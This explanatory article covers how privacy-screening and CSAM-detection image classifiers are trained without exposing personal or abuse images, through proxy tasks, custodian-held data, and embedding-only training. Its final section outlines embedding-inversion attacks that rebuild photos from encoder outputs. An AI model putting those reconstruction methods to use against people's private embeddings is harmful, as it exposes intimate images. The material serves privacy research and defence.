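# Training privacy-screening models on personal photos without exposing the photos

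## What screening models learn from, and where a photo can be exposed

A privacy-screening model is software that estimates whether a photo's owner would want to keep it private. Some phones use such a model to blur nude pictures before they open. Researchers have built others to warn people who are about to post a photo of a document or a child. All of these models learn from example photos, and the most useful examples are the ones people least want strangers to see. A developer who collects them creates another place from which they can leak. Methods for avoiding this differ mainly in who can see what, and when, so this section starts with how a screening model works and where its training photos come from.

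### From pixels to a warning

To a computer, a photo is a grid of numbers. The model in *A Few Shot Transfer Learning Approach Identifying Private Images*, by Serra, Ayyapureddi and colleagues, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. A neural network (a long chain of simple arithmetic steps) condenses these into an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers (1,000 in this model) that is similar for photos with similar content. A small final stage turns the embedding into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the photo is private. The software around the model shows a warning if the score is above a threshold.

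The final stage is easiest to follow in a model simple enough to write down. Baranouskaya and Cavallaro (2026), in *PrivLEX*, start from CLIP, a general-purpose network that gives images and sentences comparable embeddings. They took 131 kinds of personal data from a vocabulary based on European law, such as health or official identity documents, and had CLIP embed a short description of each. The closeness of a photo's embedding to each description gives 131 concept scores, $c_1$ to $c_{131}$. The model multiplies every score by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability:

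$$\hat p = \sigma(w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_{131} c_{131} + b)$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A concept pushes the prediction towards "private" if its weight is positive and towards "public" if its weight is negative.

Training is the search for good weights. It needs photos already labeled private or public, and a loss, which measures how wrong the model is on a given photo. With the usual choice, cross-entropy, a private photo that scores 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and the same photo at 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. The training program then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a slight increase in each weight. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process. It usually processes photos in batches and averages the gradients within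 each batch. Serra and colleagues used batches of 32 and went through their training data 100 times.

In the formula above, the gradient that one photo produces for weight $w_j$ is $(\hat p - y)\,c_j$, where $y$ is 1 for a private photo and 0 for a public one. This is the photo's concept score multiplied by the prediction error. The gradient therefore contains some information about the photo's content, and sending it over a network can expose that information.

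Someone also has to choose the threshold, and any choice will produce some errors. On a standard research collection, PrivLEX caught about 76% of the private photos, and about 73% of its warnings were correct. Baranouskaya and Cavallaro also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on the same photos. It caught 81% of the private ones, but only about half of its warnings were correct. Lowering the threshold similarly makes a model miss fewer private photos but flag more that aren't private.

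Both of these models are advisers. An adviser tries to predict what the owner would think of a photo, covers a wide range of content and leaves the decision to the owner. Detectors, the other family, search for one kind of content, such as nudity or child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and may set off blurring, blocking or a report. Demand for detectors is growing. Murray (2026) told the British parliament in a November statement, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, that the regulator Ofcom recommends that relevant services detect CSAM that nobody has identified before. Comparing uploads with a database of known images cannot find such material, so a model has to generalise from examples. The ideal examples for a CSAM detector are images that almost nobody may legally possess, whereas an adviser can learn from photos that are embarrassing but lawful.

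### Where the examples come from

Most research on advisers has relied on photos that people had already put online. PicAlert, an early collection, contains photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr that annotators marked as private or public. Serra and colleagues wanted to use it but found that most of the private images were no longer available, were too small or lacked a suitable licence. They kept the public photos and searched Flickr for openly licensed substitutes for the private ones under eight headings, including documents, tattoos, children and nudity indoors. Their dataset has 21,869 public photos and 1,727 sensitive ones, of which 200 show nudity. They acknowledge that none of the photos came from private albums. A model trained this way learns what private photos look like from photos that people were willing to publish, so it is hard to know how well it would work on a real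 camera roll.

Photos taken by blind people are a more realistic source of training data, because users of visual assistant apps sometimes catch a bank statement or a prescription in the frame when they photograph an object to ask what it is. *Beyond Blanket Masking* (Murrugarra-LLerena, Niu et al., 2025) describes two ways researchers have handled such material. The VizWiz-Priv dataset contains users' real photos with the private objects masked, which removes the informative part of the image. For BIV-Priv, blind volunteers photographed props, such as a fake credit card, so the content can stay visible without exposing anyone's information.

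The last source is seized abuse images, which police forces and some child-protection centres lawfully hold. A few detectors have been trained on these images without the images leaving the organisation that held them.

The definition of "private" also differs between the research datasets. The first three rows of the table draw on *The impact of abstract and object tags on image privacy classification* (Baranouskaya and Cavallaro, 2025). The last row draws on Murrugarra-LLerena and colleagues and describes a version of BIV-Priv with each private object outlined.

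| Dataset | Photos | What makes a photo private |
|---|---|---|
| PrivacyAlert | 6,800 | Three to five annotators imagine that they took the photo and know the people in it, and their judgements combine into one label |
| VISPR | 22,112 | The photo shows at least one of 67 listed attributes |
| DIPA2 | 1,304 | Four annotators rate how threatening and how severe each listed object is |
| BIV-Priv-Seg | 1,028 | The photo shows one of 16 kinds of private object, all of them props |

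Models learn different things from labels that follow a checklist than from labels that record a judgement. In 2025, Baranouskaya and Cavallaro described each photo with a small set of automatic tags and trained small classifiers on the tags alone. On VISPR, where labels follow from a checklist, classifiers given one tag per photo came within about 8 points of those given 25, and it made little difference whether the tags named objects or abstract notions. On PrivacyAlert, where labels record a judgement, five abstract tags (such as "religion" or "wedding") did as well as eleven tags for concrete things. Guessing whether somebody would mind a photo being shared is harder than spotting a passport, which is fairly easy, because it depends on more than which objects the photo shows.

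People disagree about that second task for reasons that more careful labelling won't remove. *Privacy Intelligence* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a survey of photo sharing on social networks, distinguishes what a viewer can observe in a picture, what a viewer can infer from it, and what depends on context, such as who else has a stake in it. An annotator who sees only the image can judge the observable part. But the same beach photo may be harmless among friends and damaging in front of an employer, and no label on the image records the difference. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) reports that annotators also sometimes omit attributes such as age group and hair colour, which vision-language models (AI models that handle both images and text) can help to detect.

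One response is to fit the model to its owner instead of relying on universal labels. Serra and colleagues treated every possible combination of their eight sensitive categories as the privacy preferences of one imaginary user, which gives 255 users, and trained on about half of them. Given 16 private and 16 public photos from a new user, the model reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 85%, against 66% for a conventionally retrained network. With only four photos of each kind, performance fell markedly. The imaginary users also follow a fixed rule without exception, and real people are surely less consistent. Personalisation makes exposure a more serious problem too, because the model needs the owner's own private photos.

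### One photo's path through training

Suppose a woman takes an intimate picture of herself in a bedroom mirror, with her partner asleep behind her. She backs it up to a photo service whose terms let the company train models on uploads.

The photo is first exposed when it is collected, because a readable copy is then stored on machines she does not control. Staff with the right permissions can open it, and so can an intruder who steals their credentials. If the photo had been on a public web page, a scraper might have copied it into a dataset that anyone can download. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026) documents this for LAION-400M, a huge public collection of captioned web images. The collection contains pregnancy ultrasounds, presumably posted to share good news with friends, in which private details are legible.

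The photo then needs a label, which for a dataset like PrivacyAlert means showing it to three to five strangers. This exposure is deliberate, and it is easy to overlook because discussions of machine-learning privacy tend to concentrate on attacks. Automatic labelling reduces the exposure but doesn't end it. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) describes a set of 6,736 VISPR images that two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, labelled for 22 privacy attributes. People checked only a random 65 of them, about 1%, but a developer who uses hosted models this way sends every image to the companies that run them. That matters more for the bedroom photo than for VISPR's images, which were already public.

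During training, the program must read the unencrypted pixels on every pass, so encrypting the stored files does not by itself stop whoever administers the machine from seeing the photos. Developers also look at the photos a model gets wrong in order to improve it. The PrivLEX paper prints several of the photos that its model misclassified, which is normal practice in computer vision but would be unacceptable with this photo.

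The company could use federated learning, which leaves the photo on the phone and has the phone compute the gradient. The company then doesn't need to collect the photo or send it to outside labellers, but the owner or another model still has to label it. The phone sends the company's server a model update, which is either the gradient or the resulting change in weights. Other participants, one of whom may be hostile, receive later versions of the shared model, which the photo has influenced. The server and the other participants may be able to recover information about the photo from what they receive.

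Finally, the company releases the model. If it runs on phones, anyone with enough skill can copy its weights and probe them for as long as they like, perhaps to find out whether a given photo was in the training set or to reconstruct something like it. These people start with far less than the employee who can open the original photo, but there are many more of them, and the company cannot recall the model. Even if it deletes her photo from its servers the day she asks, the weights that the photo helped to set will stay on other people's phones.

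The photo of the woman in the mirror also puts her partner at risk, though the partner never took it, uploaded it or accepted any terms. Liu and colleagues give the example of a couple, Alice and Bob. When Alice shares holiday pictures with people who know her, she reveals the relationship to people Bob would not have told. The same survey mentions bystanders accidentally caught in the background. The account holder's consent does not cover any of these people. With abuse images, the photo's owner can't be assumed to be the person who needs protection, because the person holding the photo may be the offender and the person it harms is the child in it.

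### Screening on the phone protects a different photo

Screening photos on the device, which companies often cite in response to privacy worries, protects the photo being screened but not the photos used to train the model.

Android's Sensitive Content Warnings show the difference between protecting the photos a model screens and protecting the photos it learned from. In Google Messages, the feature blurs incoming or outgoing pictures that contain nudity and warns the user. Siddiqui (2026), in *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes*, explains that a system service called SafetyCore classifies the pictures entirely on the phone, and only when an app requests it. According to Google, SafetyCore does not share its results with the company. In September 2026, Siddiqui reported code in a test version of Android 17 that would connect SafetyCore to the Photo Picker,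 which many apps use to let people choose a picture. Google had not released that feature, and users could bypass it by sending a picture as a file. These details all concern the picture someone is about to send, and Google could run the classifier the same way whether it had learned from photos of paid models, scraped web pages or customers' uploads.

The British government wants to go much further. In June 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave Apple and Google three months to stop children from sending nude images and threatened to change the law if they did not, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK’s Starmer gives Apple, Google 3 months* (2026). After the deadline, the culture secretary told Parliament that both companies had made significant commitments, including some progress on blocking nude images on children's devices, which they had previously only blurred, but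 she judged these insufficient. Nandy (2026), in *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, promised primary legislation "as soon as we can", but left open that the government might reconsider if companies solved the problem first. Under the principles in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), filters would be on by default, block nude images across the camera and third-party apps, and require an age check for any adult who wants to switch them off. By 1 December, ministers were considering CSAM-blocking software for every smartphone, and some 50 Labour MPs were reportedly among those calling for action, according to Lynch (2026) in *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones*.

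Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* that child-safety groups support the law on children's phones, while privacy experts warn about scanning. On-device screening partly addresses the privacy concern, because a phone can block a picture without sending it anywhere.

The plan also makes the training problem harder. The government says it aims to make it "impossible" for anyone under 18 to take, view or send a nude image, and a classifier with a threshold can only approach that by missing very little. Nandy cited a figure from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that takes reports of abuse images, that children themselves produce 91% of the intimate images at issue. The most useful training data for detecting these images would be other images of the same kind, but they are CSAM and a phone maker cannot simply collect them. Its engineers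 have to train on something else or take the training to a body that already holds the images.

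## Training on substitute images and leaving real ones with their custodian

Engineers who are not allowed to hold child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can still train a model on tasks that help to recognise it and for which lawful photos exist, such as estimating a person's age or recognising nudity or a child's bedroom. Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) call these proxy tasks in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*. The model learns a proxy task from accessible pictures before a custodian tests it on the real ones. The custodian here is Brazil's Federal Police, where one member of the group works.

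Researchers used proxy tasks before the term existed. NuDetective, a forensic tool from 2010, measured bare skin so that investigators could look first at the files most likely to show abuse. By 2014 other researchers had pointed out that relying on skin alone makes it easy to confuse abuse with legal pornography, and many later systems added an age estimate. This created another privacy problem. The proxy task avoids using abuse images, but an age estimator still needs photos of other children, which several groups gathered from existing datasets. Coelho and colleagues cite guidance from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, against collecting children's pictures online without proper consent.

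### Five steps, one of them on real images

Coelho and colleagues want a proxy task to imitate the working conditions of the police as well as the subject matter. Officers have few labelled examples, sometimes modest computers, and pictures that look quite unlike a public dataset. A network that tops a benchmark after studying a million labelled photos may be no use to a unit that can spare the time to label a few dozen. So a proxy task in their sense pairs a related skill, such as scene recognition, with a restriction, such as having very few examples. The protocol runs as follows:

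1. The researchers ask officers what they look for in an image and read what others have published about the data. Software can also compute statistics on a police collection without showing the researchers a single picture.
2. They pick one cue and turn it into a task with public training images, public test images and a scoring rule.
3. They run the best existing methods on the task, to learn what a new method has to beat.
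4. They design or adapt a method that suits both the task and the restriction.
5. An officer runs the finished model on real abuse images and reports the scores, which may send the researchers back to step 1.

The real images enter only at step 5, which does not change the model's weights. Nobody outside the police ever needs to see an image.

### Recognising rooms from five examples

The group chose indoor scenes for its own case study because abuse images seldom show public places, and officers interviewed in earlier studies had said that surroundings and objects give useful clues. The same officers had warned that nudity does not determine whether an image is indecent, which is a reason to consider proxy tasks other than the most popular one.

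The restriction was that the model would get only five labelled pictures of each kind of room. A network $f$ turns every picture into an embedding. For each kind of room $k$, the program averages the five embeddings into a typical one, $p_k$, and gives a new picture $x$ the label of whichever average lies closest in direction:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} f(x_{k,i}), \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_k \, \cos\big(f(x),\, p_k\big)$$

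This procedure doesn't change the weights inside $f$, even when an officer swaps in five pictures from a seizure. Coelho and colleagues argue that police forces could therefore share such a model without fear of leaking anything. That is true of the network, but the averages come from abuse images, and whether they are safe to share depends on whether someone can turn embeddings back into pictures.

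To train $f$, the group took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled web photos, and trained them further on 268 kinds of place with 600 pictures each. None of these overlapped with the eight kinds of room in the test. They compared eleven methods, but the amount of general training mattered more than the choice among the leading ones. The best method scored about 53% when pretrained on a small part of ImageNet and 72% when pretrained on all of it. The final version reached 73.5% on the test rooms, where guessing would give 12.5%. Most of its errors were confusions between bedrooms, living rooms and children's rooms. On a stricter version of the test it scored 69%, against 72% for an earlier system trained on the whole training set for those rooms, so working from five examples lowered the score surprisingly little.

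An officer labelled 374 police pictures, drawn at random from an internal collection of 4,592, by room type. When the five examples per room came from the police pictures, accuracy was 63%. When they came from the public dataset, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for each room type, so that common types don't dominate) was 43%. The two figures are calculated slightly differently, but most of the gap probably comes from the examples. With the public examples, the model mistook most living rooms for bedrooms or children's rooms. Officers had already remarked that the bedrooms in the public dataset look like something out of a magazine.

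Room recognition turned out to be a weak guide to abuse. The model got 51% right when sorting the whole internal collection into six categories, including CSAM, suspected CSAM and adult pornography. It got 65% right in a test on a second police dataset, with equal numbers of abuse images and others. *Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), which later reused the model, lists its recall in that test as 91% and its precision as 61%. With equal numbers of each, this means it also flagged almost six in ten of the other images. Coelho and colleagues think such a model would help officers spot suspect images immediately. That seems optimistic for a model that uses scenes alone, though they also suggest combining scenes with other cues.

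### Seven public models and a small one that stays with the police

Ernesto and colleagues made that combination in EISP (Ensemble for Inference in Sensitive data using Proxy Tasks), a framework that runs each image through seven models that other people had already trained. It keeps the numbers from one of each model's last layers, which hold more detail than the model's verdict. From a nudity model, for instance, it keeps 768 numbers instead of a one-word verdict.

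| Proxy model | Numbers per image | After compression | Balanced accuracy on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 768 | 256 | 90.5% |
| Indoor scenes, from Coelho and colleagues | 384 | 128 | 85.7% |
| Objects | 768 | 32 | 82.9% |
| Body pose | 768 | 16 | 82.3% |
| Scenes, trained on a large public set | 256 | 64 | 75.3% |
| Age and perceived gender | 4,096 | 256 | 52.1% |
| Skin tone | 1 | 1 | 50.2% |

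The program joins the seven lists into one vector of 7,041 numbers per image. It then shortens the vector to 753 numbers using principal component analysis, a standard compression method that replaces correlated numbers with a smaller set of combined ones. It compresses each model's list separately and keeps at least 80% of the variation. If a picture shows several faces, the age model's numbers come from the youngest, because a child's presence makes a sexual image CSAM whoever else is in it. If the program finds no face, it sets those numbers to zero.

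So far nothing has learned from an abuse image. The last component has to. It is an XGBoost classifier, a program that builds small decision trees one after another. Each tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about the vector (is number 212 above some value?) and adds a little to a running score or subtracts from it. Each new tree aims at the errors that the previous ones left, and $\sigma$ again turns the total into a probability:

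$$\hat p = \sigma\big(t_1(v) + t_2(v) + \dots + t_M(v)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the vector and $t_1$ to $t_M$ are the trees. Because the seven models have already done the difficult image analysis, the trees can learn from a small dataset on an ordinary police computer.

That dataset is RCPD, the second police collection, in which the room model had flagged so many images. It holds 2,138 images, of which 836 are CSAM, 286 are adult pornography and the rest are harmless. The Federal Police keep it, and every computation went through the responsible officer. No author from outside the police had access to the material.

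The headline result is 91.9% balanced accuracy. Ernesto and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven models, and this was the best score on the images they used to choose among them. Choosing the best of so many results inflates the score. On the fifth of the dataset that they had set aside for a final test, the same combination scored 87.0%. It found 84% of the abuse images there, and 83% of its flags were correct. When they used all seven models and rotated the training and validation images through five rounds, the average was 90.0%. A fairer estimate is between 87% and 90%.

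Ernesto and colleagues also compared the proxies with DINO, a general-purpose network that learned to represent images from unlabelled pictures, with no particular task in mind. They replaced the output of all seven models with DINO's 384 numbers and trained the same kind of trees on them. DINO averaged 87.0% over the five rounds, three points behind the proxies. On the final test, DINO scored 86.1% and the proxies 87.0%. DINO found slightly more of the abuse images there but raised more false alarms. The final test contained perhaps 170 abuse images, so DINO found only about four more. The group had also picked an early version of DINO, to suit police hardware and limit emissions, and a newer one might well do better. The better argument for the proxies is that an officer can see what drove a decision, such as nudity and a bathroom, and check it, which DINO's unnamed numbers don't allow.

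The dataset raises a bigger doubt, because a model could score well on it without judging age. A perfect nudity detector would flag all 836 abuse images and the 286 pornographic ones in RCPD, and if no other picture contained nudity it would clear the remaining 1,016. Its balanced accuracy would be 89%, about the same as the whole ensemble's. The nudity model alone scored 90.5% on the validation images, and the age model alone did little better than chance. Ernesto and colleagues acknowledge that the make-up of RCPD favours nudity detection. Their scores are therefore weak evidence that the classifier can tell an abused child from a consenting adult, which a detector on an adult's phone would have to do. RCPD's definition of CSAM also covers only children up to 13, so the classifier did not learn to detect the pictures that older teenagers take of themselves, which are a large part of what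 the British government wants to block.

The seven models and the code are public. The police keep the trees, the vectors, and a plot in which an officer could see each image at its place among the others. Ernesto and colleagues restrict the trees because a model trained on abuse images may reveal something about those images. They add that even a detector that revealed nothing could help someone search for CSAM instead of removing it. The officer who studied the plot noticed that the age model often put pictures of the same person together, although it had not grouped pictures neatly by age or gender. The vectors therefore carry some information about identity, though nobody designed them to, and that alone is a reason to guard them as closely as the images.

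### What the substitutes miss

An older study from Poland, *Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024), measured how much is lost by avoiding the real images. NASK, a research institute there, houses Dyżurnet, a hotline whose staff may lawfully review reported images. The researchers trained a whole neural network on the hotline's pictures without seeing the illegal ones. They sent code to an isolated server and got aggregated results back.

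Their best model reached 90.17% accuracy at judging whether a picture is sexually explicit. A full CSAM detector would also need an age estimator. A side experiment gives a more useful comparison. The same kind of network scored 89.57% after training on the hotline's images and 70.99% after training only on public ones, a mix of adult pornography and everyday photos. About 64% of the test pictures were explicit, so a program that called everything explicit would have scored about 64%. Training on the substitutes improved on that baseline by seven points, and training on the real images improved on it by nearly 26.

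Gutfeter and colleagues suspect that the public data and the hotline define pornography differently. Much of the public pornography came from video, where a frame may be labelled pornographic because of the surrounding footage, even if it shows nothing explicit. The hotline's harmless pictures were also unusually hard to classify, because people had seen some reason to report them and nearly half contained nudity or mild erotica.

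Other proxy tasks may lose less. Gutfeter and colleagues only swapped one training set for another, whereas Ernesto and colleagues let a small classifier adjust to real examples, and the room model improved a good deal once its five examples came from the police. Using a few real images seems to recover much of the loss. But in both countries, measuring the loss required a test on the real images, and a developer who has only substitutes can't tell whether a model would score 90% or 71% on real ones.

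Leaving the images with the custodian also makes mistakes hard to understand. The first Polish model raised false alarms on people eating, close-ups of hands and scenes with a bed. Gutfeter and colleagues discovered this because the same errors occurred on public photos, which they could open, and adding such photos to the training data fixed them. If an error had occurred only on illegal pictures, they would have seen it only as a number in a table. They also built detectors for people and body parts, partly because the output is easier to interpret for someone who can't look at the image, though these detectors were no more accurate.

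### Training on real images under custody

OpenAI took the opposite approach with the CSAM classifier it released on 16 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company trained and evaluated it with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material in the United States. OpenAI had complained in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that American law forbids companies even to stress-test their models with CSAM, real or simulated. The partnership with NCMEC gave it a lawful way to use data from past cases.

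*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes that data as access-controlled. Access control can mean that engineers never see an image, as in Poland, or only that a few named people may open one. These are very different protections for the children shown. It also matters whose machines do the training, because a copy on a company's servers is one more that can leak.

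OpenAI keeps the model on its own systems, which limits what outsiders can do with it. They can't copy the weights and probe them for as long as they like, as they could with a model on a phone. Approved organisations use the model for free through an online interface. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that approval requires a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. (ROOST makes free safety software and was OpenAI's partner at the launch, so it has an interest in praising the product.) The pictures being screened presumably have to be sent to OpenAI. That is tolerable for a website checking uploads, but it would defeat the purpose of the on-device blocking that British ministers have in mind.

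Along with the classifier, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, how well it performs and where it falls short. ROOST calls it the first for any CSAM classifier. The card gives results for photographs and AI-generated images, broken down by estimated age, race and sex. The classifier performs less well for the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

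The card also explains why a detector's precision on a test set may differ greatly from its precision in use. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a detector catches 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a test set that is half abuse images, nearly 99% of its flags are correct. On a platform where one upload in 10,000 is abusive, a million uploads contain 100 abuse images. The detector flags 85 of them along with about 10,000 harmless pictures, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. A reviewer may then open any of those 10,000 private photos. Better training data is one way to protect privacy by reducing these false alarms.

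By that measure, the new classifier looks like a real advance. OpenAI estimates, according to Newsroom America, that on user-uploaded images it would flag 48% fewer pictures than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, so each flag would be roughly twice as likely to be right. At fal, a company that hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously uncatalogued CSAM.

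The main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It was therefore two and a half to four times as likely to miss abuse of a Black child. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that this holds only if the test set is true to life, and that American racial categories do not measure what skin looks like in a photo. They still expect similar gaps in rival products, whose makers publish nothing comparable.

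Access to real images did not prevent this gap. A custodian's collection holds what people reported or police seized, which can skew it. RCPD contains mostly lighter-skinned people, which doesn't match the statistics on abuse in Brazil, and only 3% of the people outlined in the Polish data were boys. Real images did make it possible to measure the gap. A model built on proxy tasks could have the same gap, and its developers would learn of it only if a custodian had tagged enough real examples to check.

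### Whether Britain allows it

British rules may prohibit this kind of training on the Child Abuse Image Database, the country's main police collection. Citing a 2021 government document, Coelho and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the government explicitly prohibits training models on the database, even when the police handle the data, out of concern that a model could leak its training images. In November 2026, however, Rodriguez and colleagues mentioned in passing "classifiers developed using other training data", and gave those that use the British database as their example.

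These statements are hard to reconcile. The government may have relaxed the rule after 2021 or allowed exceptions, or Coelho and colleagues may have read a narrower restriction as a general one. The evidence is too weak to plan a product around, since only a passing remark suggests the rule has gone and the document suggesting it still applies is five years old. Whether it applies matters for the phone-blocking proposals, because a company that wanted real examples would then have to find another custodian, probably abroad, or use proxies and ask the police to test the result.

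### Prompting a general model instead

All of this effort would be unnecessary if a vision-language model could screen photos using only a developer's written description of what counts as private, because nobody would have to collect private photos.

Published scores for advisers are mixed. Baranouskaya and Cavallaro compared PrivLEX with GPT-4o, which worked from instructions alone. GPT-4o caught slightly more of the private photos but raised far more false alarms. By their figures, GPT-4o gives about 80 false warnings for every 100 private photos, and PrivLEX gives 28. People soon ignore an adviser whose warnings are wrong half the time. But GPT-4o is several generations old, so its score doesn't show how well instructions alone can work. The labels also limit performance, since they record what a few strangers imagined an owner would feel.

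The small model had only 131 weights and a constant to learn, so the comparison is between no training and very little. That amount of training needs few photos, which a developer could get from volunteers or from pictures already public. The case for collecting customers' private albums therefore already looks weak for ordinary embarrassing photos. Personal taste is the most likely exception, though an owner might be able to put some of that into words too.

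CSAM is different, mainly because almost nobody can check whether prompting works. Even a developer who wrote a perfect instruction could not lawfully test it without a custodian. In the United States, the ban on simulated material also rules out generating realistic test images, however well the generator protects its training data. The DINO experiment also suggests that real examples are needed, since general features came close to the specialised ones only after a classifier had learned from such examples how to use them.

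OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was already using its models to detect abuse, alongside a classifier from Thorn, an American child-safety organisation. Despite having capable general models and strong reasons to avoid handling this material, it went on to train a dedicated classifier on NCMEC's data. This suggests that it expected better accuracy, though cost may also have been a motive, since a small classifier is far cheaper to run on every upload than a large general model. A head-to-head test on NCMEC's images would show whether the dedicated classifier is more accurate.

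Even where prompting works, it still involves private photos. A hosted model receives every picture it screens, and only a model small enough to run on the phone avoids this. General models were also trained on enormous collections of web images. The pregnancy ultrasounds in the public collection are one example of what such collections contain, and the people in those pictures did not agree to have them used to train a model to recognize private photos.

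## Training on embeddings, hashes and scrambled images

A developer who needs private photos could ask their owners to send something computed from each photo instead of the photo itself. The simplest option is an embedding, the list of numbers that a public encoder such as CLIP produces from an image. The owner's phone runs the encoder and uploads the embedding with a label. The developer then trains a small classifier on the embeddings without changing the encoder's weights. The Brazilian police classifier was trained on vectors in much the same way.

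Training on embeddings sacrifices little accuracy on many tasks. *TrustCLIP* (Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) trained a single-layer classifier on the frozen features of a large CLIP model, and the classifier chose the correct scene type out of 397 for 83.4% of photos. How well this protects privacy depends on how much information about the photo the embeddings retain.

"Embedding" can mean either a grid of vectors or a single, much smaller vector. A vision transformer, the type of network inside most current encoders, cuts a photo into square patches and computes a vector for each. The CLIP model ViT-B/16 turns a photo of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 vectors of 768 numbers each, for a total of 150,528 numbers, the same as in the original photo. A last step condenses them into a single vector of 512 numbers. This is usually enough for a small classifier, but vision-language models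 generally use the whole grid.

Hive, a content-moderation company, sells a version of this arrangement with Thorn. According to the documentation for Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the service computes embeddings of an uploaded picture or video, permanently deletes the original and classifies the embeddings, so that the company stores no CSAM. In the version that combines the classifier with hash matching, Hive first compares the upload with hashes of known material and sends it to the classifier only if nothing matches. Hive still receives the original, so the embeddings don't protect the upload itself. They reduce what an intruder could later find in storage, but that benefit depends on whether someone can turn them back into pictures.

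### Turning embeddings back into pictures

An attacker can learn to reverse an encoder without ever seeing a private photo. They run the encoder $f$ on a large collection of public photos, which gives them pairs of photos and embeddings, and train a decoder $g$ to go the other way:

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big\| g(f(x)) - x \big\|$$

Here $x$ is a public photo and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all of them. The trained decoder then works on stolen embeddings.

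Another approach is to start with random pixels and adjust them until their embedding matches the stolen one. Simple versions fail on the deeper layers of an encoder, because many meaningless patterns have nearly the right embedding. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) addresses this with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture over many small steps. At each step, the program measures how far the picture's embedding is from the stolen one and changes the picture to reduce the distance. The diffusion model keeps the picture looking like a photograph as these changes bring it closer to the original.

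The table gives results for patch vectors from the end of the encoder. LPIPS and DreamSim measure how different two pictures look, and both are 0 for identical pictures.

| Encoder | Rebuilt picture | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (Lei and colleagues) | 224 × 224 | LPIPS 0.19 (earlier attacks: 0.58 to 0.60) |
| DINOv2-Base (Lei and colleagues) | 224 × 224 | LPIPS 0.14 (earlier attacks: 0.41 to 0.62) |
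| CLIP ViT-L/14 (Athanasiou and colleagues) | 512 × 512 | DreamSim 0.215 |

The results in the first two rows come from only 30 test photos, but the improvement over earlier attacks is large. In the third row, the reconstructed pixels match the originals poorly, and the reported error works out to about a fifth of the full brightness range. The reconstructions still preserve pose, layout, facial expression, skin tone and whether someone is a child or an adult. Pixel error is therefore a bad way to certify that an embedding is safe.

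Patch vectors leak so much partly because each one mostly describes its own patch. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026) found that, in Google's Gemma 3 model, masking part of a picture mainly changed the vector at the same position. The paper's attack could therefore recover the picture one patch at a time.

A diffusion model also fills in whatever the embedding doesn't determine, so a sharp reconstruction can be wrong in its details, which matters for photos of documents. In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, Zhou, Wu and Jiang (2026) tried to read random five-character codes from the visual tokens (the vectors a vision-language model reads) of 48 document pages. With two models that have no separate vision encoder and feed image patches almost directly to the language model, they recovered 42 and 46 codes exactly. With three models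 that have an encoder, they could almost always locate the code but never read it.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the encoder acts as a privacy boundary. This is plausible for random strings such as bank card numbers, which a generator can't guess from the look of the card, but it seems too strong a conclusion for scenes. Their decoder, trained on only 128 pictures, recovered little from the models with encoders, whereas Lei and colleagues, with a pretrained generator and different encoders, rebuilt whole scenes.

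### One vector per photo

A developer who collects only the single condensed vector exposes less, but still a good deal. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) uses a freely downloadable diffusion model to decode CLIP embeddings into pictures of 768 by 768 pixels. The paper does this to produce synthetic training images, but an attacker could feed stolen embeddings to the same model.

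The attacker doesn't even need access to the encoder. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, attacked single vectors from four embedding models, including commercial ones from Google and Cohere. They assumed the attacker knows the embeddings of some ordinary photos. They used up to 10,000 of these to compute a matrix that translates the unfamiliar vectors into a space they could search for matching descriptions. They also generated a rough picture from each translated vector. Given these pictures, a vision-language model named nearly half of the objects it named in the originals.

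Chen and colleagues add that one known photo is enough for some leakage, but the evidence is weak because they measured leakage by how much wording the captions shared, and captions of everyday photos share a lot of wording anyway. The result with 10,000 photos is more worrying. If the photo is intimate, a blackmailer could learn whose account to break into from just a correct list of tags.

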